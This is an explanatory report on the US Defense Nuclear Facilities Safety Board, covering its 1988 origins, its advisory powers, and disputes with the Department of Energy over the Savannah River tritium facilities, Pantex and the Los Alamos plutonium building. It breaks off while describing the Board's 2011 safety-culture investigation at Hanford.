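# The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and independent safety oversight of the US Department of Energy's laboratories, including their AI work

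## What is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and why did Congress create it?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or "the Board") is a small independent US agency that advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the plants and laboratories that make, maintain and dismantle nuclear weapons, and at certain sites that store nuclear waste. Congress created it in September 1988, and it began work in October 1989. The Board can inspect facilities, demand information and make formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer in writing, but it cannot license buildings, issue fines or order shutdowns. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, no other federal body independently oversees how the Department of Energy protects the public at these facilities.

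### An owner that regulates itself

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the weapons sites, and contractors, which are companies and universities, run them. DOE also writes and enforces the nuclear safety rules for most of its own sites, partly through internal orders that it puts into the contracts. By contrast, a separate licensing agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial nuclear power stations. The statute reflects both of DOE's roles in defining the Board's mission, which is to advise the Secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" of the facilities. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a DOE briefing, quotes this phrase.

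Self-regulation of the weapons plants goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the US Army hired private firms to build and run the bomb plants and let no outside body check their safety. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a Library of Congress history that the Board commissioned, describes what followed. In 1946 Congress made a civilian Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both making weapons and regulating their production. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and required them to hold licences, but it set up no licensing for the weapons plants. Licensing pushed the commercial regulators to write down their standards, enlarge their staff and hold public hearings. The weapons plants faced no comparable pressure, and secrecy kept most outsiders away. When Congress broke up the commission in 1974, the new NRC took over regulation of the commercial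 reactors. The weapons plants passed to DOE in 1977 and remained self-regulated.

The gap widened after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, as the NRC put resident inspectors at its licensed sites and tightened operator training. In 1981, a DOE panel under John Crawford, later one of the Board's first members, reported that the department had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements and lagged behind industry in qualifying reactor operators. Meanwhile, the weapons plants were putting off maintenance and upgrades to keep up with rising production.

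### What came to light in the 1980s

Documents made public in 1983 showed that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued. The Department of Energy argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted Y-12 from hazardous waste law, but a federal judge disagreed in 1984. The ruling allowed environmental regulators to oversee the plant's hazardous waste, but the department still oversaw its own nuclear safety.

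Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, was worse. Hearings begun in 1985 by Senator John Glenn of Ohio revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades. The plant could not account for another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride.

Between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for warheads, ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. DOE began to cut the power only in late 1986, under pressure from a National Academy of Sciences panel and a Senate committee. The evidence on worker exposure was thinner. DOE-sponsored studies found a raised risk of death from cancer and other diseases in 12 groups of radiation workers, but DOE controlled most research on the subject, and several witnesses doubted that an agency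 with that conflict of interest would find all the health effects. A 1966 report calling for major safety reforms had been kept secret for 21 years.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 made these separate scandals a matter for legislation. Energy Secretary John Herrington, who had already reorganised the department's safety offices, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine DOE's largest reactors. Its October 1987 report found that they did not share Chernobyl's inherent instability, but that nobody knew well how they would behave in some severe accidents that civilian plants had to withstand. It also found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to spot safety problems, partly because they had most of the expertise. GAO had made a related point in 21 reports between 1979 and 1987, that safety oversight inside the department lost out to production when budgets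 were set.

The department's defenders called its environmental record deplorable but its safety record good, and said critics were confusing the two. They cited injury rates, lost workdays and a fall in workers' radiation doses since 1974. They were partly right, since much of the testimony did concern waste. But injury rates mostly measure frequent, small accidents, so a plant can have a low rate for years while running a reactor in conditions its emergency cooling could not handle.

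### Why an adviser and not a regulator

By May 1987 the department accepted that it needed a permanent outside body, so Congress debated how much power that body should have. One House bill would have put the weapons complex under the NRC. The NRC did not want this role, citing its limited resources and lack of experience with weapons production, and it valued the separation between military and civilian uses of atomic energy. A second House bill, from Norman Dicks of Washington state, would have created a single administrator who could set emission standards and suspend operations. Glenn's milder Senate bill proposed a board of experts whose recommendations would not bind the Secretary, though the Secretary would need the President's agreement to reject certain ones.

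Officials from the energy and defence departments thought even this went too far. Weapons production was close to collapse, and Savannah River was the country's only source of tritium, a gas that warheads need and that decays by half about every 12 years. The officials said a safety body able to hold up the plants could "disarm the United States unilaterally". They also feared that a loosely worded mandate would let hostile groups sue to make the Board pursue trivial hazards. They argued that publicity would be enough pressure, because a Secretary who had to respond to advice in public could not ignore it.

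Glenn did not believe that. Much of what the Board and the department would discuss was secret, so the public would never hear it. Purely advisory panels also had a poor record. In the late 1950s the government's own reactor experts had called a containment dome essential for the N-reactor, a plutonium reactor at the Hanford site in Washington state, but the government built the reactor without one.

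The Senate Armed Services Committee, whose chairman Sam Nunn wanted a body that would assist the department rather than fight it, rewrote the bill. President Reagan signed the new version on 29 September 1988 as part of the defence act for fiscal 1989. It kept Glenn's outline but softened it in several places. The President would be involved only if there was an "imminent or severe" threat, or if money or weapons requirements stood in the way of a recommendation. The Board had to consider technical and economic feasibility, and its reviews of new buildings "may not delay or prevent" construction. The safety standard was "adequate protection", which the committee took from the NRC's rules for commercial plants. It means reasonable assurance that a facility will not endanger public health and safety, and the committee rejected any reading of it as zero risk. In the defence act for fiscal 2020,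 Congress amended the Board's mission to expressly cover the safety of employees and contractors as well.

Glenn called the result "a scaled-down version of my proposal". The day after the signing, a memo released at a joint hearing described 30 serious accidents at the Savannah River reactors. Du Pont, the site's contractor, had written it. The weapons complex became front-page news for months, so the scandal peaked just after Congress had settled on an advisory board. In 1989 a House member drafted an amendment to give the Board enforcement powers, and Congress had already required a review after five years of whether the Board needed them. The idea of full outside regulation returned in the 1990s, but the Board still has no enforcement powers.

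### Members, staff and sites

The President appoints the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The U.S. Code bars DOE employees and anyone with a significant financial relationship with the department from serving. The Board needs a quorum of three members to make formal recommendations. It lost its quorum in January 2025, and by 2026 it had one member left.

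A staff of about 110 does most of the Board's work. Roughly 65 per cent of them hold technical posts, which is some seventy people for about a hundred facilities. The Board spent $42.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated $42 million for fiscal 2026, against a White House request of $45 million. The White House has asked for $45 million again for 2027, with the equivalent of 120 full-time staff.

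The facilities lie at ten active sites. Five have resident inspectors, members of the Board's staff who work there permanently and write weekly public reports:

- Hanford in Washington state
- Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico
- the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads
- Savannah River in South Carolina
- Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which includes Y-12 and Oak Ridge National Laboratory

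The Board's engineers report monthly on the other five sites: Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories, the Nevada National Security Site, and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste repository in New Mexico. So two of the three weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, have no resident inspector. DOE typically sends the Board over 3,000 documents a year.

### What counts as a defense nuclear facility

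The Board's authority ends where a legal definition does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a defense nuclear facility is, first, a "production or utilization facility" that the Secretary controls and that operates for national security purposes. Roughly, that means a plant that makes, processes or uses plutonium or enriched uranium. Second, it is a nuclear waste storage facility under the Secretary's control, unless it is a repository that the NRC licenses. The first half has four exceptions:

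- the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme
- the transport of nuclear explosives or nuclear material
- any facility that does no atomic energy defence work
- any facility of the United States Enrichment Corporation, a uranium company that the government has since privatised

The original 1988 definition also left out the assembly and testing of nuclear explosives, so the Board could not oversee Pantex's main work. Congress removed that exclusion in 1991. The exception for transport seems to matter mainly for shipments between sites. In January 2024 the Board issued a recommendation on how Los Alamos moves radioactive material around its own site, after finding that the laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. Sosson also lists on-site transport among the continuing nuclear safety priorities.

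A separate clause of the U.S. Code excludes any function "relating to the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's work, although the Board may see whatever weapons information it needs. Weapons designers therefore assess whether a warhead's design could let it go off by accident. The Board can still consider whether a piece of ceiling could fall on the warhead while technicians have it open, and the department replaced ceilings at Pantex because of that risk.

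The Board's authority is therefore limited to buildings with nuclear material and a defence purpose. At Los Alamos, it covers the plutonium building but not the supercomputers or biology laboratories. Congress saw at least part of this gap at the start. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the 1988 act required the Board to study whether the department's non-defence nuclear facilities should also have independent external oversight.

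### Hazard categories and the safety basis

The Department of Energy ranks nuclear facilities by how far away an accident could do serious harm. An accident at a hazard category 1 facility, in practice a large reactor, could do serious harm beyond the site. In category 2 the harm could reach other parts of the site, and in category 3 only the area close by. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material is in the building.

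The Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility is an example of a category 2 facility. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, is building it to make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Such a plant needs a safety basis before it can operate. The contractor lists possible accidents, such as a spill, a fire or an earthquake, and estimates the radiation dose to workers, others on the site and the public if nothing stopped the accident. It then chooses controls, which are equipment or rules for staff, to prevent the accident or limit the dose. DOE approves the analysis, and the controls must stay in working order from then on.

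The designers at Savannah River assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and get out before they received any radiation dose. If that is right, the plant needs less equipment to protect them. The Board pointed out that other DOE plutonium plants do not make this assumption, and required the department to provide a written report and a briefing.

The Board's staff also found a simpler fault at Pantex, where new fire-suppression pipes had cast-iron fittings. Cast iron tends to break in an earthquake, so a quake could both start a fire and disable the sprinklers. The Board warned the department in 2024, and its staff then checked the specifications of other projects and asked about those that did not forbid the material. NNSA looked and found the fittings in the Savannah River design, and the contractors removed them from the plans before anyone had installed them. This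 account comes from the Board's own budget request, which is meant to show Congress the Board's usefulness, but the details are specific and the department could easily contradict them.

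## What can an advisory board make the department do?

The Board can make the Department of Energy explain itself, usually in writing and by a set date, but it cannot make the department accept its advice or carry out what the department has agreed to do. In 1988 officials argued that this power would be enough, because a Secretary could not ignore advice that he had to answer in public. The Board has now given advice for more than 35 years, long enough to check that claim at least roughly.

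### Reports, letters and deadlines

The Board's mildest tool is observation, which it carries out through 14 resident inspectors (DNFSB, 2026). The Board produced 249 of their short weekly reports in fiscal 2025 (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2026). For example, DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), written in June, describes a crew that went to replace valves on the plutonium building's fire water supply without all the right fittings. The crew replaced one valve, and managers postponed the rest until the end of the year.

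The department does not have to reply to a report like that. The pressure on it comes from outsiders reading the report, which became harder in July 2026, when the Board suspended publication of many of its routine reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). Some still reached the press. In October, ExchangeMonitor drew on a September staff report about two accidents narrowly avoided at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in August.

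The Board's engineers also review subjects in depth, such as fire protection at Pantex, and pass their comments to the site. If a problem seems serious, the Board writes to the Secretary. Some letters only give advice. After the government shutdown of fiscal 2026, Patricia Lee, the one remaining Board member, advised the department in DNFSB's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026) to keep enough federal safety staff at work during any future lapse in funding. Such letters can still have an effect. In July 2025 the Board sent one, for information only, about sloppy operations at a Savannah River waste plant. The plant's managers drew up 29 corrective actions and had closed 17 by the time the Department of Energy (2026) reported on the year to Congress.

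A reporting requirement in a Board letter legally requires the department to supply a report, a briefing or both by a date the Board sets. According to GAO, the Board sent 20 letters with technical reports in fiscal 2024, and 10 of them included a reporting requirement. One of these, from August 2024, concerned lithium-ion batteries in the backup power supply of the Device Assembly Facility, a nuclear explosives building in Nevada. In December 2024, the site responded to one of the Board's concerns by declaring that its safety analysis might be inadequate, and it put a temporary measure in place while engineers did more work.

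The department can also answer the Board and disagree. In June 2025 the Board asked about the ageing hoists at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which workers would need to escape the underground repository. At the briefing that September, DOE officials agreed that the hoists were unreliable but denied that this was a safety problem, and the law did not require them to do more.

Until recently, DOE generally replied to the Board. It answered 21 of 25 reporting requirements in fiscal 2023, by its own count, and completed 13 responses in fiscal 2025. Meetings and briefings with the Board fell from 29 to 12 between those two years, although DOE supplied more documents. The first half of 2026 was much worse. In a July report to Congress, the Board counted three answers to reporting requirements and listed five new requirements that DOE had missed since January (DNFSB, 2026). DOE faces no penalty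 for missing a deadline, but the Board can write again and tell Congress.

### Investigations and hearings

The Board can also open a formal safety investigation, hold public hearings and issue subpoenas. Its most recent completed investigation began when workers at Pantex alleged problems in the quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe while technicians assemble and take apart weapons. In October 2025, the Board sent the department its results, which listed 19 ways to improve safety and identified five as the most useful. The department's reply was due on 15 April 2026, but it did not send one.

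A hearing puts officials on the public record, as the Board's hearing on Los Alamos did in fiscal 2023, but the Board can't make a ruling afterward. It uses investigations and hearings to gather information, and must issue a recommendation to get a formal decision from the Secretary.

### How a recommendation works

The law sets out the steps in some detail:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, and the department has 30 days to comment.
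2. The Board considers the comments, sends the final text to the Secretary and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The public then has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part. The Board may allow more time.
4. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to send the Board an implementation plan, or 135 if it gives notice that it needs longer. It then has a year to carry out the plan. If it takes more than a year, it must explain the delay to Congress.
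5. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then makes a final decision and has to publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
6. The Board closes a recommendation by letter once it is satisfied with the work.

If the threat is imminent or severe, the Board also sends the recommendation to the President, who decides whether to accept it. Otherwise, the Secretary normally decides any dispute.

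The Board has issued a little over sixty recommendations since 1990, about half of them in its first five years and four since the start of 2019. They range from the condition of single buildings to management issues such as safety culture, the subject of Recommendation 2011-1. The department accepted nearly all of them at least in part, and only two accepted recommendations were still open at the end of fiscal 2025.

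| Recommendation | Issued | DOE's response | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1, accident controls at Pantex | February 2019 | Accepted | Closed January 2025 |
| 2019-2, Savannah River tritium facilities | June 2019 | Rejected | DOE's rejection final since January 2020 |
| 2020-1, DOE's nuclear safety rules | February 2020 | Accepted at least in part | Open, with 11 of 17 milestones complete |
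| 2023-1, on-site transport | January 2024 | Accepted | Open, with one of six deliverables complete |

The high acceptance rate overstates the Board's influence. The department sees a draft of each recommendation before the Board finalizes it, so the two sides can settle some disagreements early. Accepting is also easy, since a Secretary can accept a recommendation and leave the work to successors. Work on Recommendations 2020-1 and 2023-1 has stalled because their implementation plans depend on new safety standards or directives, and the department has paused all new ones to comply with executive orders. In the first half of 2026, the department met none of the commitments that were due or overdue under its implementation plans.

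### The recommendation that DOE rejected

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of warheads. Workers at Savannah River extract it and load it into small reservoirs. The gas is hard to make safe because it is flammable and, when it burns, turns into radioactive water, which the body absorbs easily and ordinary filters don't catch. The worst accidents in the site's analysis include an earthquake that starts a fire. Co-located workers, who work near the tritium buildings but not in them, would be most at risk and might have little warning.

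The Board and the department had been discussing the hazards of the Savannah River tritium facilities for most of a decade when the Board sent a draft recommendation in early 2019. NNSA replied in April with a list of what it was already doing. The Board wrote in *Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities* (2019) that it appreciated this work but still saw a need for the recommendation, and it issued the final version on 11 June. It was concerned that a large release of tritium could cause radiation sickness or death among a significant number of people. It asked for measures to reduce the danger soon, permanent controls to prevent or limit a release, and a check on whether the site could find and treat the victims.

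After a 45-day extension, the department rejected the entire recommendation on 10 September. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, then head of NNSA, gave the reasons on behalf of the Secretary in *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019), which is the department's fullest case against a recommendation.

She wrote that the site had already reduced the immediate danger by cutting the amount of tritium in its buildings. The high doses came from a deliberately extreme calculation, which assumed that all the tritium in all the buildings escaped within 20 minutes and that nobody took shelter or got help. Even then, the dose to the public stayed below the department's guideline. For permanent controls, the contractor had a new safety basis almost ready and a strategy with 19 commitments for reducing doses to co-located workers. A new building, the Tritium Finishing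 Facility, would replace the oldest one and withstand an earthquake. To prepare for emergencies, the tritium staff ran about 50 drills a year. A formal recommendation, she argued, would therefore duplicate work in progress and slow it down.

The answer on public doses was good, but the Board was mainly worried about workers. In December it reaffirmed the recommendation unchanged because it thought DOE's plans would not "fully address the high consequences to workers" in the near or long term. NNSA's *Notice of Availability* (2020) quotes the Board's letter and replies that the letter contained no new substantive information and ignored NNSA's analysis.

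The Board feared that the department had rejected the recommendation because most of the likely victims were its own employees and contractors, whom DOE might not regard as part of the "public" that the Board was meant to protect. Leone (2020), in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*, reported that the department avoided arguing the point. NNSA insisted that the dispute was about analysis and not about the Board's authority. In December 2019, Congress settled the legal question by adding workers to the Board's mission. The department still made its rejection final about two weeks later, on 3 January 2020. SRS Watch, a group that monitors the Savannah River Site, called the rejection the first in the Board's history (*In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation*, 2019).

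The Board continued to use its weaker tools. In June 2020 it sent the department a staff evaluation that SRS Watch (2020) described as critical of what DOE had done so far. In a letter of 4 October 2023, the Board required a report and briefing within six months and every year after that (DNFSB, 2023).

NNSA had expected to approve the new safety basis in 2019, but in 2023 it was planning to put one into force in 2024. The Tritium Finishing Facility was on hold. The contractor had scheduled six possible physical upgrades for 2031 to 2043 and had not begun feasibility studies for three of them. Before August 2023 the tritium plant had approved and run only one drill scenario. Staff can repeat a scenario, so the claim of 50 drills a year could still be true, but it is much less reassuring. The Board judged that the emergency programme could not prepare workers for the major accidents described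 in the plant's safety basis.

The Board had also changed its position and now wanted many smaller improvements, made faster. It conceded that there was no simple solution short of building a new tritium complex, and that the calculated worker doses might never fall below 100 rem, roughly the level at which radiation sickness begins.

NNSA sent its first annual report in March 2024. Its second, NNSA's *Annual Report on Ongoing Initiatives* (2025), showed progress in some areas. The new safety basis had been in force since October 2024, with extra controls against fires, vehicle crashes and dropped loads, and the emergency staff was at full strength. But NNSA did not expect the two new earthquake-resistant fire suppression systems until about 2037. It had dropped two of the other upgrades because they would do little to reduce worker doses, and paused a third. It had also delayed the Tritium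 Finishing Facility to free money and people for bigger plutonium and uranium projects. It now expected the facility to start up in fiscal 2035, and the old building will stay in use until then.

The next report was due on 4 April 2026. The department missed the date without explanation, and by early July the Board still did not have the report.

The improvements continued after DOE rejected the recommendation, and the department might have made all of them without the Board. It is less clear that the rejection sped up the work, which was the department's main argument for it. The reporting requirement did give the Board a dated public schedule, so anyone could see when the work fell behind. The 2026 report was missed, so the schedule lacks its latest entry.

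### A recommendation that DOE accepted

In February 2019, the Board issued Recommendation 2019-1 after finding accident scenarios at the Pantex plant for which the safety basis did not provide adequate controls. Any such accident could involve a nuclear explosive, so the possible consequences were worse than at almost any other site. The department accepted the recommendation and wrote a plan.

In January 2024 NNSA told the Board that it had finished everything in the plan. The Board kept the recommendation open and asked for a briefing on whether the changes had worked, which NNSA gave in December 2024. On 30 January 2025 the Board closed the recommendation, citing better safety documents for work on the B61 bomb, and noted that NNSA would extend the improvements to the plant's other safety documents. In the same letter it listed five safety issues that were still open, including the performance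 standards for special tooling (the equipment that holds and lifts weapon parts) and the footwear that prevents static sparks. The Board required a written report on these issues, which NNSA sent in August 2025.

So the process worked, but it took almost six years, while the law's default for the plan is one year. The Board can also close a recommendation while the hazard remains. In May 2025 it closed Recommendation 2012-1, on a contaminated plutonium building at Savannah River known as 235-F, but DOE does not expect to finish decommissioning the building until fiscal 2030, and the Board still asks for updates.

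Cost may be the important difference between Pantex and the tritium case at Savannah River. Much of the Pantex work consisted of better analysis, procedures and tools, but full protection at Savannah River would have required a new complex. Recommendations seem to work best when the department can comply within its existing buildings, which is a fairly serious limit at sites where the buildings are the problem.

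### The plutonium building at Los Alamos

The Board has probably argued longest over PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos where workers make pits. Two hazards dominate its history. One is criticality, an accidental chain reaction that starts when too much plutonium comes too close together and can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation. The other is an earthquake followed by a fire.

For years, both the Board's staff and NNSA's own reviewers found fault with criticality safety at Los Alamos. In 2011 technicians broke the safety limits by lining up plutonium rods to take a photograph, and around that time many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left. In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused most work in the plutonium facility, and full operations took years to return. The Board could not have ordered the pause, but its warnings and NNSA's were both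 part of the pressure on him.

By March 2025 the situation was much better. The Board reviewed criticality safety at Los Alamos, Savannah River and Y-12 and found that all three had well-established programmes that kept operations safe, but it warned that contractors had trouble keeping staff. At the time, the department still sent the Board an annual report on criticality safety, which let outsiders see whether specialists were leaving again. The department missed the report due in January 2026.

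The Board has had less success in the earthquake dispute. In Recommendation 2009-2 it warned that a fire after an earthquake could expose the public to a dose more than a hundred times DOE's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed combustible material and strengthened parts of the building. The two sides then disagreed about how the structure would behave in a strong earthquake and how much credit to give its safety systems. They also disagree about how to contain plutonium after an accident. The Board prefers active confinement, in which powered fans pull air through filters. The department prefers to rely on the building itself, a passive approach that could let unfiltered air escape in some accidents.

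In fiscal 2024 DOE gave the Board a draft of a new safety basis for PF-4, and NNSA took some of the staff's comments into account before the laboratory submitted it for approval. But in a review of 10 October 2025, the Board found that parts of NNSA's safety case depended on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified", some of which were not cautious enough. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the Board's main complaint in the review was that the department had put upgrades for making pits ahead of safety work, including improvements to fire protection and glove boxes. The department has a reason to hurry, because Congress has told it to make 30 pits a year by 2030. KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) reported on a study by outside researchers, which found that a plutonium accident at the laboratory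 could kill more people than federal officials had estimated.

Fires are another problem. Workers handle plutonium in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. On 15 June 2026 a team was using a furnace in one of them to test the baking of a resin for recovering americium, a radioactive element that builds up in plutonium. The resin was clean, and the box held no nuclear material apart from residue. The workers left the furnace running, as their permit allowed, and came back to smoke and flames. They shut it down and set off the fire alarm, which also closes the dampers between boxes. The fire burned itself out without hurting anyone or spreading contamination. The cause was unclear, since the furnace should have been far too cool to ignite the resin.

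DOE standards call for automatic fire suppression in glove boxes, but most of those in PF-4 don't have it. Around 2017 managers approved an alternative, in which fire experts would study the work in each box and recommend other precautions. The inspectors wrote in the following week's DNFSB activity report (2026) that this fire was the fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023 without an adequate fire evaluation of the work. In three of the four, staff had changed the job in ways that added fire hazards, and nobody had evaluated the change. If that keeps happening, the alternative no longer offers the protection that justified leaving out automatic suppression.

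Four small fires are not many, and "preventable" is the inspectors' judgement. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) reported at the end of July that there was still no public explanation of the cause. Still, the episode gives a fair picture of what the Board can do. Its inspectors reported the earlier fires, and the fourth happened anyway. But they raised the missing evaluations with managers within about two weeks, and the story reached the local press. Without them, the public would probably have heard of one harmless fire at most.

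### What the Board can take credit for

There is no clean test of whether the Board makes the weapons sites safer, because serious accidents are rare and there is no similar set of plants without a Board to compare them with. The law requires the Board to report each year on improvements that resulted from its own actions, as PolicyRisk's *§2286e Reports* summarises it, so in these reports the Board assesses its own work. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, has argued that past recommendations saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents. This is hard to confirm or refute because nobody can count accidents that did not happen.

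DOE's own reports are better evidence, because the department has little reason to exaggerate the Board's influence. They support several modest claims. The Nevada site reopened its battery analysis after a letter from the Board, and the Savannah River waste plant wrote corrective actions after another letter. DOE closed out the Pantex plan, and the Board's staff saw better safety documents as a result.

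The Board shares the credit more evenly at the new pit plant at Savannah River. It kept raising its concerns in public until the project changed, but DOE's internal experts also deserve a good share. The Board had objected to the assumption that workers would notice an accident and get out in time. In fiscal 2025 NNSA upgraded the glove boxes and fire suppression, added local alarms and adopted a stronger container for plutonium oxide, and in May 2025 the Board commended the changes. But DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which checks safety from inside the department, had documented concerns about worker protection there in December 2021. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023), the Board cited the findings of DOE's own safety organisations when it renewed its demand for a final answer in December 2023.

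Laboratories find some problems without the Board's help. In June 2026, staff at PF-4 ran a routine query of the laboratory's tracking database and found nuclear material that had been in non-standard containers outside the glove boxes for several years. The quantity was small and within the building's limits, and the inspectors simply reported it.

The Board's attention is also uneven. Its online archive, DNFSB's *Letters*, which includes letters from the department, holds 570 letters about Hanford, 195 about Los Alamos, 51 about Livermore and 27 about Sandia. This is partly sensible because Livermore and Sandia handle less nuclear material, but they have no resident inspectors to make up for the lower attention.

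### The proposal to abolish the Board

In June 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, a Republican and former submarine officer, wrote to White House budget director Mick Mulvaney and proposed abolishing the Board or at least shrinking it. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported on the letter that October.

Sullivan mainly argued that the Board duplicated the department's own work. In 1988 the department had weak safety rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. Since then it had written detailed nuclear safety regulations and built up its own inspectors, so he regarded the Board as a leftover from the Cold War. Closing it would save about $31 million a year. Critics add that every letter takes up the time of engineers who could be fixing something, and that a recommendation can push a site towards expensive protection against very unlikely accidents. Gordon-Hagerty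 made essentially this argument about one site in her reply on tritium two years later.

The Board was also in a poor state to defend itself. In 2018 two outside assessments, by the National Academy of Public Administration and the inspector general who covers the Board, found that feuding among the members had damaged its work. Staff morale was low, and people who dealt with the Board doubted that it could do its job. GAO reported in 2025 that the Board had since carried out 36 of the 41 management recommendations from these reviewers and GAO.

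Congress did not take up Sullivan's proposal. It kept funding the Board and widened the Board's mission two years later. Other Board members had opposed him, and there are reasonable replies to each of his points.

The argument about delay is the weakest. The Board cannot stop work, and the longest delays described here were the department's own. McMillan paused PF-4, NNSA put the Tritium Finishing Facility behind other projects, and the department froze the directives that two open recommendations depend on. The cost argument is stronger, since nobody has added up the hours that DOE and its contractors spend answering the Board, but the Board's own budget is small and the department decides which upgrades to pay for.

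Duplication is the serious objection to the Board, and Sullivan was right that it exists. At the pit plant and in the criticality dispute, people inside DOE had found the same faults. But those people work for a Secretary who also has to deliver the warheads. The Board's staff do not, so they are a second check when people inside DOE lose an argument over money or schedule.

The duplication argument also depends on the department keeping enough safety staff of its own. In July 2025, after changes to the department's workforce, the Board required a briefing on those changes every six months. By July 2026 the department had not responded.

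## What has the Board found about safety culture at the department's sites?

The department's own safety staff can catch problems only if people on the sites report them and managers act on the reports. Safety culture is the set of habits and incentives that determine whether they do. The Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2015) defines it as an organisation's "values and behaviors modeled by its leaders and internalized by its members", which make safe work the overriding priority.

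The Board's best-known findings on safety culture come from Hanford. In 2011 it concluded that managers on a huge construction project there were discouraging engineers from raising safety problems. The department disputed this, but seven months later its own assessors reported a similar problem.

### How assessors measure safety culture

No instrument measures safety culture directly, so assessors combine several methods and look for results that agree. The department's assessors at Hanford used methods developed from research the NRC began in 1987. Assessors had also used them in 2002 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, after the NRC shut it down over serious corrosion.

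Safety culture reviews start with documents, which show who is responsible for what and how information should travel between units. Documents can reveal gaps in this system, but not whether people use it. In 2010 department reviewers judged the contractor's formal processes for raising concerns at Hanford generally effective. The Board found that staff seldom used these processes and that not everyone trusted them.

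Interviews and focus groups can explain why people keep quiet, if they trust the interviewer. During the same 2010 review, managers escorted staff to their interviews, which the Board thought could easily stop people from speaking freely. Assessors also ask interviewees to score their organisation against written examples of good, moderate and poor practice. In 2015 they interviewed 349 people and asked almost all of them to score four of ten behaviours, so each behaviour's score came from at most about 140 people across two organisations.

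Assessors also sit in on planning meetings and watch how staff respond to events. Only this method records what people do rather than what they report, although people may behave better with an assessor in the room.

Surveys reach the most people and show trends. Most of the Hanford survey was a commercial questionnaire about how employees think they need to behave to fit in, such as by avoiding blame or helping colleagues. The assessors added questions about speaking up. Small changes in wording can make trends unreliable. In 2015 the assessors reversed the question on whether managers tolerated retaliation, and had to warn readers not to compare the answers with earlier years. About a third of the people they invited did not respond, and the most wary employees may be among them.

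None of these methods measures the chance of an accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, has used the same questionnaire to compare nuclear plants that performed well with those that performed badly, and the department's assessors used its data as a benchmark. A poor score is a reasonable warning sign, but assessors cannot use it to identify which pipe or calculation is wrong.

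In 2011 the Board used a method closer to a legal inquiry. Its deputy general counsel led the investigation, and its staff questioned witnesses and collected documents about particular events. This method can establish in detail what happened to a few people, but it is less useful for estimating how many others feel the same way.

### The complaint at Hanford

The Waste Treatment Plant at Hanford is meant to turn much of the site's 56 million gallons of radioactive tank waste into glass for permanent disposal. Bechtel National, an engineering company, began building it in 2001 under the supervision of a DOE site office, the Office of River Protection.

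Walter Tamosaitis was an engineering manager on the project for URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor. At a managers' meeting on 1 July 2010, he raised concerns about whether the plant's vessels would mix the waste well enough and about the technical grounds for declaring the mixing problem solved. Managers removed him from the project the next day. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011) reported that he had also questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone that brought it a bonus of several million dollars.

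Tamosaitis wrote to the Board on 16 July, alleging that managers had removed him for raising safety issues and that the project's safety culture had failed. Within two weeks, the Board agreed to investigate. It left the retaliation claim to others and asked whether the culture he described existed and could make the plant less safe.

By May 2011 the Board's investigators had interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. They took some of the testimony under oath in closed hearings. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), the text of Recommendation 2011-1, presents two findings from the investigation.

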